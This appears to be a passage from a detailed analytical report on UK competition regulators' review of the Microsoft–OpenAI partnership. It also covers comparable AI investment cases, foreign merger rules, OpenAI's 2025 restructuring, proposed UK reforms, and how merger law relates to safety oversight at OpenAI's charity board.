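The charge rested on events at the CMA that BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* describes. The government had asked regulators for ideas to stimulate economic growth. In January 2025 it removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, because it was unhappy with his response, and made Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK, interim chair. In February it told the CMA to prioritise "pro-growth and pro-investment interventions". Rosa Curling, Foxglove's co-executive director, said that the CMA had sat on the case for over a year and then, within weeks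 of Gurr's arrival, decided that everything had been "absolutely fine all along".

Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, who signed the decision, wrote on LinkedIn that it was not "a clean bill of health" on competition. He added that merger control "must of course operate within the remit set down by Parliament". He also said that the CMA was "not blind" to how long the case had taken, and that the companies' relationship had kept changing. When the BBC asked about Foxglove's criticism, the CMA pointed to this post. The post answers the complaint that the CMA had approved the partnership, which it had not done, but does not address the change of chair.

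Foxglove's main evidence is the timing, which is ambiguous. Microsoft announced the looser compute terms in the same month that the government replaced Bokkerink, so either event could explain why the CMA finished the case in March.

Other evidence is mixed. Well before Gurr arrived, the CMA had adopted the crucial premise that Microsoft's influence dated from 2019. Under Bokkerink, it had also found that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with the French AI developer Mistral, or Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Those comparisons are imperfect because the facts were easier. The CMA found that Microsoft did not even have material influence over Mistral, and it stressed that Google's agreements with Anthropic were not exclusive.

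In 2024 the CMA had also been willing to stretch its powers. It restarted the clock in the Google case, and it treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as the acquisition of an enterprise, which Weil calls a significant expansion of its jurisdiction. In April its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, warned that it would step up its use of merger control on AI partnerships. The March 2025 decision looks cautious by comparison. But the bolder approach had not led the CMA to block anything either, since it cleared the Inflection deal in the first phase.

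By law, the government has no say in an ordinary merger investigation, and the published record contains no sign that ministers or Gurr intervened in this one. Politics could still have mattered without an instruction. Because there is no clear line between influence and control, officials had room for judgement, and a climate hostile to intervention could have made them less willing to pursue a difficult case. Macfarlanes suggests that the CMA may have been relieved to avoid a contentious review while the government was focused on growth and investment. That seems plausible, but it does not show that the CMA would have found control under a different chair.

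Business lawyers also criticised the delay, for the opposite reason. Weil complained that the CMA had put companies through investigations of two to fifteen months in four of its five AI partnership cases, only to find it had no jurisdiction. Weil doubted that the CMA could have substantiated its concerns about Microsoft and OpenAI, given how many developers were competing to build foundation models. But it also thought some would see the case as a missed chance to explain when such partnerships might harm competition in other markets. According to BusinessCloud, Alex Haffner, a competition lawyer at Fladgate, said the CMA had decided the case on purely procedural grounds. That is fair in that the CMA never ruled on competition, but its finding on control still required a detailed judgement about how the two companies worked together.

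Microsoft welcomed what it called the CMA's "careful and prudent consideration of the commercial realities". Those realities had changed in Microsoft's favour during the inquiry. In the spring of 2024, Microsoft still had an observer on the board of OpenAI Nonprofit and exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's compute, and OpenAI had not yet raised its $6.6 billion. If the CMA had decided the case then, it might still have found only influence, but ruling out control would have been harder.

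## What other checks exist on ties between AI developers and their investors?

The CMA examined four other AI deals in 2024 and found that only one was a merger, though Microsoft bought no shares in that deal. Three of the results below come from the CMA's case pages, *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024), *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) and *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). The Amazon result comes from the CMA's decision summary, *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, and the date of that decision comes from Silicon Republic's *UK competition watchdog closes Amazon-Anthropic probe*.

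| Deal | Decided | Result | Where the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft / Mistral | 17 May 2024 | Did not qualify | Control: no material influence |
| Microsoft / Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Cleared | Competition: a merger, but no realistic prospect of serious harm |
| Amazon / Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Did not qualify | Size: Anthropic too small in the UK, influence left undecided |
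| Google / Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Did not qualify | Control: no material influence |

The easiest case was Mistral, in which Microsoft had put €15 million into bonds that would convert into less than 1% of the company. The CMA still used its decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), to explain when a contract alone could confer influence. A deal to supply compute or distribute models can do so if the developer depends on its partner enough for the partner to influence its commercial policy. Warning signs include exclusivity and a need for the partner's consent. Mistral got most of its compute elsewhere and also sold its models through Amazon's platform, whereas OpenAI at the time had one compute supplier and needed Microsoft's consent for some of its plans.

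Hirst (2024), in *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, objected that this dependency test was so vague and broad that it cast suspicion on almost any investment of this kind. The Google case suggests the CMA applied the test with more restraint than he feared. Although Google supplied Anthropic with money, compute and a sales channel, and had a right to be consulted on significant business issues, the CMA found no material influence.

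The Amazon case may matter more in future than it did in 2024. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Amazon announced another $5 billion for Anthropic in April 2026, with up to $20 billion to follow. If Amazon already had material influence over Anthropic by 2024, only a rise to de facto control would now count as a merger. If it gained that influence later, the CMA could review the gain. The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence by 2024, so Amazon could one day argue that its influence began when Anthropic was too small to review, much as Microsoft dated its influence over OpenAI to 2019.

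### Why hiring a team counted as a merger

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including two of its co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and a promise not to sue over the hiring. In *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA considered whether Microsoft had acquired an enterprise or only "bare assets", a distinction the UK Supreme Court had drawn in an earlier case. A company may acquire an enterprise by taking over a working combination of staff and equipment, but not by recruiting staff and buying equipment on the open market.

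Microsoft argued that its hiring of Inflection's staff was ordinary recruitment. Each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer, and the deal did not depend on a minimum number of acceptances. Inflection kept its chatbot, Pi, and its intellectual property, which it remained free to license to others.

The CMA answered that AI products go out of date quickly without the people who develop them, so the team is the core of the business. With the team and the licence, Microsoft could continue Inflection's plans for consumer products. Microsoft also had to agree to lend some of its new employees back to Inflection for a transition period. This is good evidence for the CMA's view, because if a company needs its former staff to keep its products running, much of the working business has probably moved with them.

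Microsoft gained control over the Inflection team's work by becoming their employer. OpenAI's staff and models, by contrast, stayed in a company that Microsoft did not run, so the CMA could ask only whether Microsoft's existing influence had grown into control.

Under the CMA's reasoning in the Inflection case, it could probably have treated the move as a merger if OpenAI's staff had carried out their November 2023 threat to join Microsoft. Because Altman returned, the staff stayed at OpenAI, and whatever Microsoft gained from the crisis was too little for the CMA to review.

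The Inflection deal met the share-of-supply test because Microsoft's chatbots, including ChatGPT, drew more than 25% of UK web visits to chatbots. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, added between zero and five percentage points. The CMA cleared the deal because Pi had few users and rivals could easily copy its features. The CMA had the power to review Microsoft's ties to Inflection, a minor competitor, but not its ties to OpenAI, the market leader.

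### Brussels, Bonn and Washington

European Union merger rules apply only when one company gains lasting control of another, meaning decisive influence over it. They have no equivalent of the UK's material influence test. Fortune (2024) reported in May that European regulators saw no need for a formal investigation because the partnership fell short of a takeover. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, confirmed in June that the Commission had found no lasting control, but said it was sending further questions about the exclusivity terms. The Commission could ask these under the EU's rules on restrictive agreements and abuse of dominance, which do not require a merger.

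Germany had a test much closer to the British one. Its merger law covers "competitively significant influence", which can fall well short of control. On 15 November 2023, two days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the Bundeskartellamt, the German competition authority, announced that the partnership did not require merger approval because OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany when Microsoft gained its influence. A later increase in influence could lead to a different result. The CMA faced the same problem, since Microsoft had also gained its influence before OpenAI had much business in the UK.

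The United States has the broadest test of the three. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company from buying any part of another's shares if the purchase may substantially lessen competition, even if control does not change. Purely passive investments are exempt. The authorities can challenge a deal years later. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did not bring such a case against Microsoft over OpenAI. In January 2024 it used its power to study industries to order Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships.

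The FTC's staff published their findings a year later, warning that such deals could limit other developers' access to compute and engineers, make it costly for developers to change cloud provider, and give cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. These concerns overlap with the CMA's, and the FTC could examine them without first deciding who controlled whom. But in the study, the FTC neither accused any company of breaking the law nor imposed a remedy.

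### What changed at OpenAI after the decision

When the CMA decided the case, it knew that OpenAI planned to restructure. It limited its conclusion to the partnership "in its current form", which allowed it to open a new case if the terms changed.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The for-profit business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares instead of capped returns. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft received about 27%, which it still held in April 2026, according to Creative Collaboration's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* (2026). OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services.

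Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again on 27 April 2026 (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). They published the main points in matching statements, and OpenAI titled its statement *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*.

| Term | March 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's financial interest | Capped share of profits | About 27% of the shares | 27% of the shares |
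| New compute for OpenAI | Microsoft has right of first refusal | Right of first refusal ends | Microsoft is "primary cloud partner" |
| Models sold through the API | Only on Azure | Only on Azure | Any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| Licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, except for AGI | Exclusive until AGI, with access until 2032 | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |

OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed total. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the share at 20%. The payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, so a claim to have built AGI would not end them.

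These changes probably do not amount to a new merger in UK law. Microsoft already had material influence over OpenAI, and strengthening that influence through a 27% stake does not create a new case. The stake does not obviously give Microsoft de facto control either, because the OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors. The case for control is also weaker than it was in 2025, because Microsoft has since given up most of the exclusive compute and licensing rights that worried the CMA then.

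Revenue from OpenAI also makes Microsoft more dependent on it. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of the company's total and more than it earned from either Xbox or search and advertising. A $250 billion purchase commitment ties OpenAI to Azure for years, but with that much revenue at stake, Microsoft has strong reasons to keep OpenAI satisfied.

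The CMA could still review the partnership again if Microsoft moved up to de facto or legal control, for instance by buying out other shareholders or gaining a say over the board. If Microsoft instead sold most of its shares and its remaining rights no longer gave it material influence, regaining that influence later would probably count as a new merger, and the 2019 date would no longer be an obstacle to review.

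Other investors do not have Microsoft's history with OpenAI, so material influence would be enough for them to meet the first condition. Amazon announced in February 2026 that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to 陆. The CMA could in principle find it easier to review Amazon's relationship with OpenAI than Microsoft's, but it would still have to show that Amazon had gained influence through its money and contracts, and to act within the time limit.

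The CMA published its full decision in the Microsoft case in April 2025, and as of June 2026 the case page listed no later steps. The case therefore remained closed, though a new inquiry would normally appear on a separate page.

### A closed list for influence and control

The government wants to make it easier for companies to predict which deals the CMA can review. In the UK government's *Refining Our Competition Regime* (2026), a consultation that opened on 20 January, it proposed to limit the CMA to five factors when it assesses material influence or de facto control:

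- shareholdings or voting rights above a threshold, for example 15%, or any shareholding or votes "in combination with other factors"
- seats on the board or the right to appoint directors
- special voting rights or vetoes over strategic decisions
- access to confidential strategic information
- "commercial, financial, or consultancy arrangements"

Compute and licensing agreements would almost certainly fall under the last of these. Both are commercial arrangements in the ordinary sense, and the government describes the list as putting the CMA's existing practice into law. The CMA supported the list in its response, *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, and asked for no additions. It is very unlikely to have done so if it thought the wording excluded the kind of contract at the centre of its AI cases.

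Informal pressure like Microsoft's offer of jobs to OpenAI's staff in November 2023 is harder to classify because it is not a shareholding, a veto or an arrangement with the target company. Such an offer might count as one of the "other factors" that can add weight to a shareholding, but only if that phrase covers factors outside the list, in which case the list is not really closed. Otherwise, the CMA might have to disregard the kind of event that prompted this inquiry. Ministers could add factors later, but probably too late for the case that exposed the gap.

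The list also doesn't specify how much more an investor needs to move from influence to control, which is the hardest problem. It names the evidence that the CMA may consider, but the same five factors apply to both levels. CMA guidance would still mainly determine where that line falls. The government is considering giving ministers a formal role in more of the CMA's guidance, and the CMA replied that it was concerned about its independence. People who suspected political pressure in the OpenAI case would have more reason for suspicion if ministers gained a say over merger guidance.

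Another proposal would replace the independent panel in second-phase merger cases with committees appointed under the CMA's board. At least half of each committee would come from outside the CMA's staff. The change would not have affected the OpenAI case, which ended in the first phase, but it would involve the CMA's leadership more closely in decisions on later cases that reach the second.

The reforms were still unfinished in late 2026. Global Legal Post listed the change to the two tests among reforms confirmed in May, but on 30 October the UK government's *Refining our competition regime* page still said that officials were analysing the responses. The page attributes the proposals to the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government", so a successor government will have to settle the final wording and take it through Parliament.

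### Rules for Microsoft's business software

Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can also act without a merger. It can give a company strategic market status if the company has substantial and entrenched power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance, and can then set rules for its conduct in that activity. On 16 October 2026, in *Proposed decision* (2026), the CMA proposed giving Microsoft this status for its business software. It must make a final decision by 13 February 2027.

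Giving Microsoft strategic market status could address the CMA's earlier concern about productivity software. The CMA could then, for example, require Microsoft to let rival assistants work inside Word and Outlook on terms similar to Copilot's, or restrict how Microsoft bundles Copilot with Microsoft 365. OpenAI might even benefit, since ChatGPT competes with Copilot for business customers. Designation would not impose these rules by itself, because the CMA has to consult on each requirement separately.

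The power would not extend to OpenAI's own choices. A rule for Microsoft's business software could not oblige OpenAI to supply its models to Microsoft's competitors or change who appoints OpenAI's directors. It also would not cover Azure as a cloud business unless the CMA designated that activity too.

A company designated as having strategic market status must tell the CMA before it completes certain share purchases worth at least £25 million, including those that take its stake in a company with UK links past 15%, 25% or 50%. The duty applies only to shares and votes, so a compute contract alone would not trigger it. Microsoft's 2019 investment probably would not have triggered it either, because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK.

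### Safety and the charity's board

OpenAI's founders gave a charity control of the company so that its board could put safety and the public benefit ahead of profit. The events of November 2023 led many people outside competition law to ask whether a board can do that when the company depends on investors for billions of dollars. None of the competition powers described above was designed to answer that question.

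Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who left OpenAI's board in November 2023, argued in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance at AI companies could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and that governments needed to regulate. They were parties to the dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal, so their account is not neutral, but they had seen that pressure from inside the board.

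Merger review addresses investors' influence over safety decisions only indirectly. The test of control concerns a company's commercial policy. A decision to delay a model for safety reasons is partly commercial, so an investor's power to overturn it could count as evidence of influence. But the CMA would then ask whether that influence harms competition. If Microsoft pushed OpenAI to release models sooner, customers might get more choice and lower prices, and a competition authority could see that as a benefit.

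The CMA's inquiry into Google and Anthropic shows its narrow interest in how AI developers are governed. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is intended to hold the company to its public mission. *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) notes that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no trustee worked or had worked at Google. The CMA was checking whether Google could influence Anthropic through the trust, so it had no reason to ask whether the trust could protect safety against commercial pressure in general.

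Merger law can be misleading here, because ten investors with no control between them can put as much commercial pressure on a board as one investor with a great deal of influence. The CMA reasonably treated the arrival of new investors in OpenAI in October 2024 as a sign that Microsoft's hold had weakened. But those investors also wanted a return, and press reports at the time said they could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years.

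UK ministers can intervene in some mergers on public interest grounds, which the government lists as media plurality, financial stability and public health emergencies. They have separate powers for national security. AI safety is not a listed ground, and adding it would not have let ministers intervene in the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership, because the CMA found no merger.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI's charity is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had the clearest power over the question. State law makes them responsible for ensuring that charities use their assets for their stated purposes. Both reviewed the 2025 restructuring and agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted conditions. The charity keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders'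 financial interests. A safety committee of the charity's board can also stop the release of a model.

These conditions address investor pressure more directly than anything the CMA could have ordered, though they depend on directors being willing to use their powers. In November 2023 the charity's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive and did so, but it reversed the decision within five days. The attorneys general can act if OpenAI breaks its commitments, but their authority comes from the charity's role, so they have no comparable power over an AI developer that was never controlled by a charity.
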